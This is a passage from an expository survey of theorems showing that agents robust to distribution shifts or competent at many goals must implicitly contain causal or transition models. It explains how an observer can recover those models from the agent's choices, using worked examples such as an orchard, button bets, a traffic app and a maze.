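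The observer also chooses the reconstructed model's variables, an issue that *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises. An observer who thinks in terms of nets and ripeness will get a model of nets and ripeness, even if the agent's workings divide the orchard differently. The same work notes that the reconstruction requires unlimited exact answers from the agent. Richens and Everitt's algorithm estimates the switching point by choosing values of q at random and counting how often the agent makes the comparison decision. With 1,000 queries, the estimate of 0.8 would typically be off by about 0.02, even for a perfect agent. *Math for AI safety* lists how much the method degrades with limited samples as an open problem.

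Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that someone tells the agent about each intervention. The orchard machine knew the exact value of q, whereas a real machine would have to work out for itself that something had changed. Richens and Everitt reply that announced changes are easier to handle. An agent that copes with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcements, so it must have at least the knowledge that the easier task requires.

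The reply is logically sound, but it helps only if some agent can cope without announcements. The orchard machine could not, because it observes nothing. It would have to follow the same policy whether someone had made all the fruit ripe or all of it unripe, so its regret would be at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the announcements and studies agents that must infer the change from their own experience.

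The policy oracle also does not specify how the agent arrives at its policies. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have either of two hidden diseases. After a cure eliminates one of the diseases, the doctor tries decisions at random and sees which ones relieve symptoms. An observer could still learn how the diseases are related from the policies the doctor settles on, but the doctor need not have known this beforehand, because the experiments supplied the information. Richens and Everitt therefore limit their conclusion about what agents must have *learned* to agents that adapt without retraining.

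### Robustness to fewer changes

Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with a smaller set of interventions must still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full network. In the orchard, the amount of knowledge required depends on which interventions are left out. If the machine only has to cope when someone replaces the fruit, the observer can learn that 55 percent of the fruit is normally ripe, but nothing about the nets. A machine that stored only that number would perform perfectly. If the machine also has to cope when someone removes the nets, but only in mixtures where q is at least 0.7, the observer will see it ship every time. The observer can then conclude only that the probability of ripeness without a net is between 0.71 and 1.

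Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much uncertainty remains in such cases. They assume that the agent has a causal world model and picks the best decision according to it. They also assume that the model is correct about the effects of every decision in the training environment. An observer who also sees those effects tries to predict what the agent will do after a new intervention.

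In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In training, A succeeds in 40 percent of patients and B in 60 percent. Blood pressure also matters, and 40 percent of patients have a particular level of it. The AI then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything in the training environment, including how often each outcome occurs with each level of blood pressure. In the first model, when blood pressure is fixed, A succeeds in 20 percent of patients and B in 80 percent, so an AI with this model would choose B. In the second, A succeeds in 80 percent and B in 40 percent, so the AI would choose A.

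The training data don't show whether A or B would work better after the intervention, because 60 percent of the patients had a different blood pressure and nobody has seen how they would respond at the new level. Among the other 40 percent, B succeeds more often, which contributes 20 percentage points to its overall advantage over A. The unseen responses could add or subtract up to 60 points, so B's advantage after the intervention could be anywhere from −40 to +80 points. The range would be narrower if more patients had naturally had the new blood pressure.

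The range also narrows if the agent's model is correct in several environments, for example because it has experienced experiments on some of the variables. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data were. Knowing how common each observation is in the new environment helps somewhat. Suppose the AI in the medical example moves to an older population, in which 90 percent of patients have the blood pressure that 40 percent had in training. With this information, the observer can calculate that B's advantage lies between −55 and +100 points, but still can't tell which treatment the AI would choose.

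## What must an agent know to reach many goals in one environment?

The orchard machine had a single task and had to cope with many changes to its environment. An agent can instead be competent at reaching many different goals in an environment that never changes. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that does this well must have learned an approximate transition model, which predicts the results of its actions. But such a model can lack causal knowledge that the agent needs once someone alters the environment.

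### Environments, goals and failure rates

Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a *controlled Markov process* with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and these probabilities never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other.

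The agent receives a goal instead of rewards from the environment, and it either achieves the goal or fails. The simplest goals require a particular state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A *sequential goal* lists several of these to achieve in order, and its *depth*, n, is the length of the list. A goal may also let the agent choose between several lists. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must all work, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair fails with the chance that it doesn't find an engineer.

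The theorem covers agents whose failure rate is at most δ for every goal of depth n or less, which means that

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

If δ is 0.1 and the best policy achieves a goal 80 percent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. The failure rate is regret expressed as a fraction of the best possible result.

### A series of bets

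The proof shows how an observer could work out a transition probability from such an agent's choices. In the example of the light with two buttons, button A might turn the light on 70 percent of the time. An agent with only immediate goals would not reveal this number, because it only compares one button with another. The observer therefore needs a goal that makes the agent compare two possible results of pressing A.

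The observer offers the agent two ways to succeed. If the agent presses A first, it succeeds if the light comes on at most k times in the next ten presses of A. If it presses B first, it succeeds if the light comes on more than k times in the next ten presses of A. The first press registers the agent's choice and doesn't count toward the ten. Before each counted press, the agent must return to the state where the light is off.

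After the first press, the agent can do nothing to improve its chances except carry out the ten presses. The best policy is therefore to bet on the likelier result:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

A perfect agent presses B for every k up to 6 and switches to A at 7. The observer can conclude from this switch that the button works between 64.5 and 74.1 percent of the time, since the agent would have switched at a different k if the rate were outside this range. With 100 presses, the agent would switch at 70, which would narrow the range to between 69.4 and 70.4 percent. The number k has the same role as the weight q in the orchard. The observer needs to see only the agent's first press in each bet, not the light.

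An imperfect agent's choices reveal almost as much. If its failure rate is at most 0.1, it can make the wrong bet only when the less likely result has at least a 47.4 percent chance. If it switches its bet at 7, the probability is therefore between 63.5 and 75 percent.

Strictly speaking, the observer recovers the estimate the agent acts on. An agent that planned as if A worked 40 percent of the time would switch at 4, and the observer would conclude that A works about 40 percent of the time. The theorem assumes a low failure rate, which rules out large mistakes of this kind, so the agent's estimate must be close to the true value. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, right or wrong, if we assume only that the agent acts consistently with it.

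The observer must also know which goal the agent is pursuing. Richens and colleagues compare the series of bets with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from an environment and a policy, and the series of bets derives the environment from a goal and a policy.

### How accurate is the recovered model?

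If P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each counted press adds two items to the goal, one for pressing A in the right state and one for the result. The first press adds one more item, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.17 at that depth and about 0.05 at a depth of 201, or 100 tries. The bound is looser than the ranges in the light example because it must hold even for agents that usually fail. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to δ/√n plus 1/n.

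A poor agent can still reveal a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but at a depth of 2,001 the error is still at most 0.05. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If pressing A breaks the light one time in a hundred, the error for an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 201 is at most about 0.01. That is as large as the probability itself, so the agent may be acting as if the light could never break.

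Real agents are unlikely to keep the same failure rate at every depth, because small shortfalls can multiply over a long goal. For example, an agent with 95 percent of the best possible chance of completing a task once has only 36 percent of the best possible chance of completing it 20 times in a row. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for any fixed level below 1, an imperfect agent's failure rate reaches or exceeds that level at some depth. Their proof covers agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state, so it doesn't cover agents that remember their past actions.

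Lu and colleagues therefore assess an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They ask it to bet on exactly r successes or exactly r + 1, and prove that for transitions on which it does well enough,

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where δ must be below 0.5. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 21, this gives 0.06 instead of 0.17. But the second term doesn't shrink as n grows, because exactly 70 and exactly 71 successes in 100 tries are almost equally likely, and an imperfect agent may bet on either. From about n = 530, Richens and colleagues' bound is the tighter of the two.

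Lu and colleagues need the true probability of a transition, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether the transition passes, so their method can check an agent's knowledge of a known environment but can't discover an unknown one. They demonstrated the method in a 625-cell maze with an agent that had explored only part of it. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. But it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. An agent can evidently be competent in one part of an environment while knowing little about the rest.

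### Recovery from unreliable agents

Richens and colleagues tested a procedure for recovering an agent's world model in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent explored at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, then built an explicit model from what it had seen and used it to plan. The recovery procedure had access only to the agent's choices.

The experiment used simpler bets than the proof. For a button that works 70 percent of the time, the agent might have to choose between betting on ten successes in a row, which has a 2.8 percent chance, and betting on k failures in a row. Two failures in a row have a 9 percent chance and three have a 2.7 percent chance, so a perfect agent switches to betting on the successes when k reaches 3. From that switch, an observer can infer that the button works between about 70 and 75 percent of the time.

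All the agents violated the theorem's condition. At every level of experience and every depth, they failed completely at some goals that the best policy had a chance of achieving. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, for which the theorem gives no bound. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 when the longest goals had a depth of 10, and 0.031 when they had a depth of 600. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. This would be expected if the inexperienced agents' own models were inaccurate, since longer goals can reveal an agent's mistakes more precisely but can't correct them.

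The experiment shows that recovery can work when an agent is good on average but unreliable on some goals. It doesn't show that agents without an explicit model acquire an implicit one, because every agent in it had a model from the start.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that simpler two-part goals are enough to recover the transition probabilities from an agent. The goal "ten successes in a row, or three failures in a row" combines only two sequences of results, whereas "at most seven successes in ten tries, or more than seven" combines 1,024. If the agent's failure rate is below 0.5 on all goals of the simpler kind, the error in the recovered probabilities shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

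Hardly anyone would train an agent on these goals, although they are simple to state. A button that works 70 percent of the time would work 100 times in a row in about three of every 10¹⁶ attempts. An agent learning by trial and error would never see such a goal succeed, so it would have no direct way to learn which bet was better. Harwood and colleagues also object that the original theorem's class of goals "feels unnatural", which is one reason they study ordinary rewards instead.

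Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot be trained to handle long and varied goals without learning a world model. Since the model can be implicit, this is compatible with Brooks's objection to explicit representations. But it limits what any design can achieve. If an environment's transition probabilities are too hard to learn in advance, no agent can arrive there with a guaranteed low failure rate on long goals, so it would have to learn after arriving.

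### Averages and random choices

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes drops this assumption, but requires a failure rate below 0.5. An agent that tossed a fair coin for every bet would win half of them whatever the transition probability was, so its failure rate would never exceed 0.5, and its choices would reveal nothing about that probability. The error bound is also looser for randomized policies. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.36 at a depth of 21 and 0.08 at a depth of 201.

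*What Capable Agents Must Know* allows random choices and also replaces the worst-case condition with an average. The agent's failure rate, averaged over all transitions and all values of k, must be at most δ̄. Let N be the number of tries, and let rₖ be the probability that the agent bets on more than k successes. The observer's estimate is

P̂ = (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_N − ½) / N

rounded up to 0 or down to 1 if it falls outside that range. In the light example, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" for the seven values from 0 to 6, which gives an estimate of 0.65. If the agent made the wrong bet one time in ten, whatever the value of k, the estimate would still be 0.62.

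The theorem bounds the average error over all transitions:

average |P̂ − P| ≤ t/√N + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The number γ, which can take any value between 0 and ½, separates clear bets from close ones. A bet is clear if the better side has a chance of at least ½ + γ. Choosing the wrong side of a clear bet costs the agent at least a fraction c of the best possible chance, so it can't do this often without raising its average failure rate. Its choices in close bets may be arbitrary. But close bets occur only when k is near the expected number of successes, and they make up a smaller and smaller share of all the bets as N grows.

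With γ = 0.25, t is about 1.73 and c is about 0.67. If the average failure rate is 0.02, the first two terms add up to about 0.20 for 100 tries and 0.05 for 10,000. The second term stays at 0.03 regardless of the number of tries. An agent with this average could fail completely at 2 percent of its goals, perhaps including every goal that involves one rarely used button. One might then learn nothing from its choices about what that button does. The average condition is much easier for a real agent to meet, but it no longer guarantees accuracy for any particular transition.

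### What is causal about the recovered model?

The recovered model predicts what happens when the agent chooses an action. This prediction gives the action's causal effect only if each result is equally likely when someone imposes the action from outside. *What Capable Agents Must Know* makes this a separate assumption, but allows the two probabilities to differ by a small amount ε and adds ε to the error bound. The assumption can fail if a confounder outside the recorded state, such as a robot's battery level, affects both the agent's choice and the result.

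If the assumption holds, the agent's policy contains answers to questions at Pearl's second level, but only about interventions that are the agent's own actions. It need not contain answers to third-level questions, about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the agent pressed button A and the light came on, the transition model doesn't in general determine whether button B would have worked too, just as recovery rates with and without a treatment don't determine which patients it cured. An agent can achieve every goal as well as possible without knowing the answer, because it can never return to the same moment and press a different button. In an environment without chance, however, the transition model also gives the result of each action not taken.

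### Many goals compared with many environments

The transition model also leaves out causal relations between variables that change in the same time step. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two such variables, X and Y, where X causes Y. To see what an agent can do without knowing that X causes Y, suppose both are lamps. A red button resets both lamps. X then comes on half the time, and Y matches X 80 percent of the time, like the two coins. A green button instead lights X half the time and Y 65 percent of the time, independently.

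An agent that knows these probabilities can plan for any goal. To light Y at the next step, it should press green, which has a 65 percent chance of working, against 50 percent for red. To make the lamps match, it should press red, which has an 80 percent chance, against 50 percent for green. The probabilities are the same whether X controls Y after a reset or Y controls X, so the agent doesn't need to know which.

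Suppose the agent's goal is to light lamp Y, and someone jams lamp X on and tells the agent so. If X controls Y, red works 80 percent of the time and is the better choice. If Y controls X, red still works only 50 percent of the time, so green is better. An agent that knew only the original transition model would have to guess, and a wrong guess would lower its chance of success by 15 percentage points. Competence at every goal in the original environment therefore doesn't guarantee competence after this one intervention.

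Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. This is right for the lamps, where both kinds of competence involve the same two variables. In general, the two theorems concern different kinds of agents:

| | Many goals | Many environments |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The goal | The environment, through interventions |
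| What stays the same | The environment | The utility function |
| What the agent observes | The whole state | Possibly only which intervention took place |
| Effect of its decisions on the environment | They change the state | None |
| What its policy reveals | The probability of each next state, given the state and the action | The causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects the utility |

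The orchard machine had to know how nets affect ripeness, but it could ignore any part of the orchard irrelevant to its one task. An agent that must reach every state can't ignore any part of its environment, because any part may appear in its next goal. Robustness on one task can therefore require deeper knowledge of fewer things than reaching many goals does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* therefore treats range of goals and range of environments as two dimensions of generality, and studies agents that need both.

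A transition model contains some information about causes besides the agent's own actions. If lamp X affected lamp Y one step later, the chance that Y is lit next would depend on whether X is on now. The model would include this dependence, which would be causal as long as nothing outside the recorded state affected both lamps. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge an agent needs to be competent at many goals. They suggest that agents might form a hierarchy like Pearl's, in which each wider kind of competence requires a further degree of causal knowledge.

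## Do the guarantees survive hidden states, unannounced changes and actions that alter the world?

Real agents rarely meet the conditions of the theorems described so far. The orchard machine's decisions had no effect on the orchard, and someone told it about every intervention. The agent with the light and the two buttons could see the whole state of its environment. Researchers have since dropped each of these assumptions and found that a competent agent must still know a good deal about its environment, though this knowledge doesn't always amount to a causal model.

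### Actions that alter the environment

Suppose a traffic app predicts each morning whether the north road or the south road will be faster, and scores a point when it is right. Some drivers follow the prediction, which adds traffic to the road they were told would be faster. This task is *mediated*, meaning that the app's decision changes the environment in a way that affects its own score. Richens and Everitt exclude mediated tasks from their theorem, but Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that agents must also have learned a causal model if they can adapt to distribution shifts in these tasks.

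They also give an algorithm for extracting the model from the agent's decisions. Ceriscioli and Mohan's earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes a version for agents with zero regret. As in the orchard, the observer works backward from the utility and calculates each probability from the point where the agent switches decisions. The observer also fixes the variables through which the agent's decision could act.

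To find out how traffic affects speed, for example, the observer sends most drivers down the south road, whatever the app predicts. The prediction no longer influences anything, so the test works as it did in the orchard, with a blocked north road as the comparison. The app switches its prediction when the weight q is 5/7, so the north road is faster with probability 0.7 when most drivers are on the south road. A second test, with most drivers on the north road, gives 0.1, so traffic affects speed. (The probabilities come from Ceriscioli and Mohan's own example, which leaves the variables abstract.)

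In this version, the observer must already know the direct effects of the agent's decision, such as how drivers respond to the app, because the agent's choices may not reveal them. Suppose drivers ignore the app, and on half of all days most of them take the north road. Predicting "south" is right 60 percent of the time, and predicting "north" 40 percent. Now suppose that on nine days in ten, most drivers take whichever road the app recommends. Predicting "south" is right 36 percent of the time, and predicting "north" 16 percent. "South" is better by 20 points in both cases, and the best prediction is also the same in both after every mixture of local interventions on traffic and speed. The app can therefore have zero regret without modeling whether drivers follow its advice.

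As in the orchard example, the observer must also know the utility function and all the variables, including common causes, and the task must satisfy a version of domain dependence. The workshop paper leaves the case of agents with nonzero regret to future work.

If several agents share an environment, one robust agent can be enough to recover the whole causal model. Suppose a controller sets the traffic lights on both roads. As long as the controller follows a fixed policy that depends on what it observes, the observer can treat the controller as part of the environment and query only the app. With the recovered model, the observer can calculate the controller's best policy after any shift.

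Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the algorithm to *partially observable Markov decision processes*, in which an agent acts repeatedly but sees only some of the variables. The observer considers two consecutive time steps and gives the earlier decision a fixed policy, which turns it into an ordinary variable. Only the reward at the later step counts, so the observer needs to know what the agent would do if that were its only reward. If the environment's rules never change, two steps reveal the causal relations within every step and between steps. The observer could then find out whether lamp X controls lamp Y, which the transition model in the last section left open.

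If the rules do change, observing only two steps can be misleading. In one of Ceriscioli and Mohan's examples, a farm's irrigation system makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has almost no effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already soaked. An observer who studied only two rainy days would conclude that irrigation doesn't affect the soil.

### Hidden states

When an agent can't see the whole state, environments that work differently can look the same. Suppose a sealed box has a button and a light that comes on after half of all presses. The box might toss a coin at each press, or it might toss the coin one press ahead and store the result. In the second box, the hidden state determines what happens next, but an agent could never tell the two boxes apart by pressing the button. It can do as well as possible at any goal that concerns the light without knowing which box it has.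 Other differences show up only after a long time. If a third box breaks after 1,000 presses, an agent whose goals never take that many presses doesn't need to know.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* therefore asks what an agent must be able to predict about its observations. At some point in its history, the agent bets on whether a certain event will follow a fixed series of actions. As in the last section, a bet is clear if the likelier side has a chance of at least ½ + γ, and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). If the agent's average failure rate is at most δ̄ and a share s of the bets are clear, then

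chance of choosing the wrong side of a clear bet ≤ δ̄/(sc)

With γ = 0.25, a failure rate of 0.02 and half the bets clear, this chance is at most 6 percent. So the agent must be able to predict which side is more likely in most clear cases.

These bets don't reveal how likely an event is. Suppose a screen starts blank, then shows either 0 forever or 1 forever, whatever the agent does. If 0 is more likely, an optimal agent makes the same bets whether the probability of 0 is 0.6 or 0.9. With the light and the two buttons, ten presses gave ten independent results, so the observer could learn the probability by varying the number of successes in the bet. The screen shows the same result every time the agent looks, so any bet that isn't certain to win or lose is equivalent to a bet on 0 or 1.

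The observer can recover the probability by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the screen will show 0 with probability 0.7, and the observer offers ten lotteries in turn, with chances of 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95 percent. A perfect agent prefers the bet on 0 to the seven lotteries with chances up to 65 percent, so the observer's estimate is 7/10. For K lotteries and an average failure rate of δ̄, *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that

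average squared error ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and a failure rate of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15.

An agent that makes such predictions well also needs memory. Suppose it is in a dark room and must bet on whether a button will turn on the light. The chance is 25 percent if it heard a fuse blow earlier and 75 percent otherwise. The room looks the same either way. An agent that doesn't remember the noise must make the same bet in both cases, so it will often be wrong in one of them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that an agent's average failure rate is at least c/2 times the share of cases in which its memory fails to distinguish two histories that call for opposite clear bets. For γ = 0.25, c/2 is a third, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.02 can confuse such histories in at most 6 percent of cases.

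The theorem does not cover differences that the agent never has to bet on. It also measures competence only by the bets. The agent announces its bet without affecting the environment, and the series of actions is fixed in advance, so the task is close to pure prediction. It is less surprising that low regret requires good predictions on prediction tasks than a similar result would be for ordinary tasks.

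Cifuentes reaches a stronger conclusion about hidden states, under a different assumption about goals. He proves that his version of the theorem about many goals, which allows random choices, also holds for agents that see only part of the state. The observer can still recover the hidden transition probabilities. For goals with n tries and a failure rate δ below 0.5,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n

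where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. For P = 0.5 and 100 tries, it is at most 0.12 even if δ is 0.4. The bound is the same whether the agent sees everything or nothing.

An agent that sees nothing doesn't know when it has completed a try, but it doesn't need to. The observer offers the same bets as before, for example on whether button A will work more than seven times in ten tries. The agent chooses a side with its first action and can then act at random. It will eventually make all ten tries by accident, and each has the usual chance of success. Its only real decision is which side to choose, and for that it needs to know the transition probability.

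Random action can even be better than a fixed response to each observation. In one of Cifuentes's examples, two states look the same but require different actions to reach the goal. An agent without memory gets stuck if it always responds to the same observation in the same way, but eventually reaches the goal if it acts at random.

The result depends on defining success in terms of the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals concern only what the agent observes. When all states look alike, for example, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions between them. An agent could not learn to choose well between bets on hidden states from its observations alone, but it could if a trainer who saw those states rewarded it for success. The result also ignores how long the agent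 takes. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less, since wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

### Unannounced changes

The argument about the blown fuse also applies when someone changes the environment without telling the agent. If the change reverses the best decision, the agent has to notice and remember it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* proves this for agents that pursue ordinary rewards and start in one of several environments without being told which.

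The theorem concerns two environments that require different actions in the same state. Suppose that any good policy reaches this state with probability at least ρ, after t₁ steps in one environment and t₂ in the other. Suppose also that no action is good in both environments, and that every good action is worth at least g more than every other action. Let β be the discount factor, by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If the agent's regret is at most ε in both environments, then the probability distributions of its memory in that state must differ by at least

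1 − ε/(ρβ^t₁ g) − ε/(ρβ^t₂ g)

as measured by their *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

For example, suppose the agent is certain to reach the state after one step, the discount factor is 0.9, the value gap is 0.5 and the regret is at most 0.05. Each fraction is then 0.05/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.11, so the distance is at least 0.78. If both environments were equally common, someone who could read the agent's memory could correctly identify its environment at least 89 percent of the time.

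The proof first shows that the agent can't often choose badly. Each wrong action adds at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the regret, so an agent with an average regret of 0.05 can choose wrongly at most 11 percent of the time. It must therefore choose actions that are good in the first environment at least 89 percent of the time there, but at most 11 percent of the time in the second environment, where they are wrong. This is a difference of at least 78 percentage points. The agent's choice depends only on its memory and its goal, and the goal is the same in both environments, so its memory must differ by at least as much.

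The bound is weaker for later decisions because discounting makes late mistakes count less. If the agent reaches the state after ten steps, the distance need only be 0.43, and after 16 steps the bound is zero.

The theorem applies only if the agent can find out which environment it is in before it reaches the state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* tests the result in a maze that shows why. A corridor leads to a fork, with one exit up and another down. The agent knows which exit it should reach, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals whether they are. When the agent first arrives at the fork, it has to guess, so its regret is too high for the theorem to apply. If it tries one action and returns to the fork, it can remember what happened.

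The experimenters trained several neural networks on this task, then used a simple classifier to try to identify the environment from each network's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier was right about half the time for every network. The table shows its results for later visits and how often a second program mispredicted the agent's next position at the fork.

| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy, later visits | Prediction error using the network's activity | Prediction error without it |
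|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Remembers the last three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its past actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, but told the environment | 100% | Not tested | 0% | 50% |

The networks with memory separated the environments almost perfectly, as expected from the theorem. They still failed in 12 to 25 percent of episodes. Lack of information probably wasn't the cause, since a recurrent network that was told which environment it was in also succeeded only 78 percent of the time. The network without memory did worse than the 50 percent it could have achieved by always taking the same action at the fork. It often hesitated there until time ran out, which the experimenters attribute to contradictory training signals from the two environments.

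The last two columns test a second theorem, on whether an observer can recover the transition model from the agent's memory. The theorem requires a condition that low regret doesn't guarantee. The memory must contain enough information to estimate the value of every action for additional goals, each of which tests a prediction about the next state. If these estimates are accurate to within 0.05, and the goals test every relevant prediction exactly, an observer can decode each prediction from memory to within 0.1. The condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because an agent that can estimate these values can already predict the next state.

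In the maze, the most successful network with memory was not the one whose transitions were easiest to decode. The network that remembered three steps succeeded 88 percent of the time, but its activity reduced the prediction error by less than a third. The recurrent network that saw only positions succeeded 75 percent of the time, and its activity reduced the error by almost two thirds. This is only one small maze, with eight training runs for each kind of network, but it illustrates that better performance doesn't always come with a more decodable model.

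Distinguishing two environments requires much less information than having a causal model of each. In the maze, an agent needs only one bit of memory to record whether the actions are swapped, and a rule to reverse its usual actions if they are. It doesn't need to know whether someone crossed two wires or turned the controller upside down. If the same actions are best in two environments, it doesn't need to distinguish them.

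A causal model helps when there are too many possible changes to learn a separate rule for each. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) shows how an agent could use one. The agent starts with a causal model and a set of interventions that might have taken place, and assigns a probability to each combination of hidden state and intervention. It updates these probabilities with every observation. Suppose a delivery rover thinks the ground is equally likely to be dry or icy, and its wheels grip 90 percent of the time on dry ground but only 30 percent of the time on ice. If the wheels slip on the first attempt, the probability of ice rises to 88 percent. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that accounting for unknown interventions in this way preserves the mathematical structure that standard planning algorithms rely on.

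Their result shows that a causal model and a set of possible interventions are enough to plan for unannounced changes, but not that an agent needs them. In the maze, the one-bit agent would do as well as one that planned with a causal model. If someone instead swapped "left" and "right", the one-bit agent's rule would be useless, but the planner could work out what to do, provided its set of possible interventions included that swap.

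## When does training data determine cause and effect?

The delivery rover could allow for icy ground because it started with a causal model. The competence theorems imply that a robust agent must have such a model, but they don't establish whether it could have learned one, which depends on its data. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, defines a causal fact as *identifiable* if it is the same in every model that satisfies the stated assumptions and generates the observed distribution. If the fact differs between two such models, more data of the same kind won't show which is right, as with the two coins in the first section.

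### What observation leaves open

Suppose a hospital's records show that half of all patients received a treatment, that half recovered, and that recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. The treatment might be useless, but Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second model that fits the same records. In that model, a quarter of the patients would recover only with the treatment, and the doctors never give it to them. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 percent.

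Their *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that gaps like this are normal. Pearl divides questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. For a given structural causal model, a level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches its answers at the lower level also matches them at the higher one. The theorem states that if a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that any level collapses is zero.

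Observational data (the first level) never determine the effects of all interventions (the second). If some variable affects another in the true model, a second model in which a single hidden variable sets all the others can reproduce the same data. No observed variable affects any other in this second model, so it gives different answers about interventions. If no variable affects another in the true model, one can add an effect that does not show up in the data, as in the hospital example. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) summarizes the result as "correlation never implies causation absent assumptions". There are exceptions between the second level and the third (counterfactuals). For example, if X is a fair coin and Y always copies it, experiments settle every counterfactual.

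Observational data can leave out a large amount of causal information. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of environments with n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, however large n is. Answering the interventional questions takes a number of bits proportional to n². A learner could therefore predict such an environment perfectly and still lack nearly all the information it would need to act there. This is a worst case, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their own theorem doesn't rule out causal inference. The theorem shows that causal inference needs assumptions or experiments as well as observations.

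### Graphs that fit the same observations

Suppose three neighbors, Ann, Ben and Cleo, answer a yes-or-no question every week. Each says yes half the time. Ann and Ben agree 90 percent of the time, and Ben and Cleo agree 80 percent of the time. For anyone who knows Ben's answer, Ann's gives no further information about Cleo's. Ben might be copying Ann, with some mistakes, while Cleo copies Ben. Ann and Cleo might both be copying Ben. Or Ben might be copying Cleo while Ann copies Ben. All three arrangements produce exactly the same data, but they differ once someone bribes one of the neighbors to say yes:

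| Who copies whom | Cleo says yes after a bribe to Ann | Ann says yes after a bribe to Ben | Cleo says yes after a bribe to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann → Ben → Cleo | 74% | 50% | 80% |
| Ann ← Ben → Cleo | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Ann ← Ben ← Cleo | 50% | 90% | 50% |

These graphs are *Markov equivalent*, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. Here the only one is that Ann's and Cleo's answers are independent given Ben's. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that no set of independence tests can distinguish such graphs.

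A fourth arrangement produces a distinctive pattern in the data. Suppose Ann and Cleo each toss a coin to choose yes or no, and Ben says yes exactly when both of them do. Ann's and Cleo's answers are independent, but they become dependent once we know Ben's answer. If Ben says no and Ann says yes, Cleo must have said no. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that only one graph on three variables fits this pattern, the one in which both outer variables cause the middle one.

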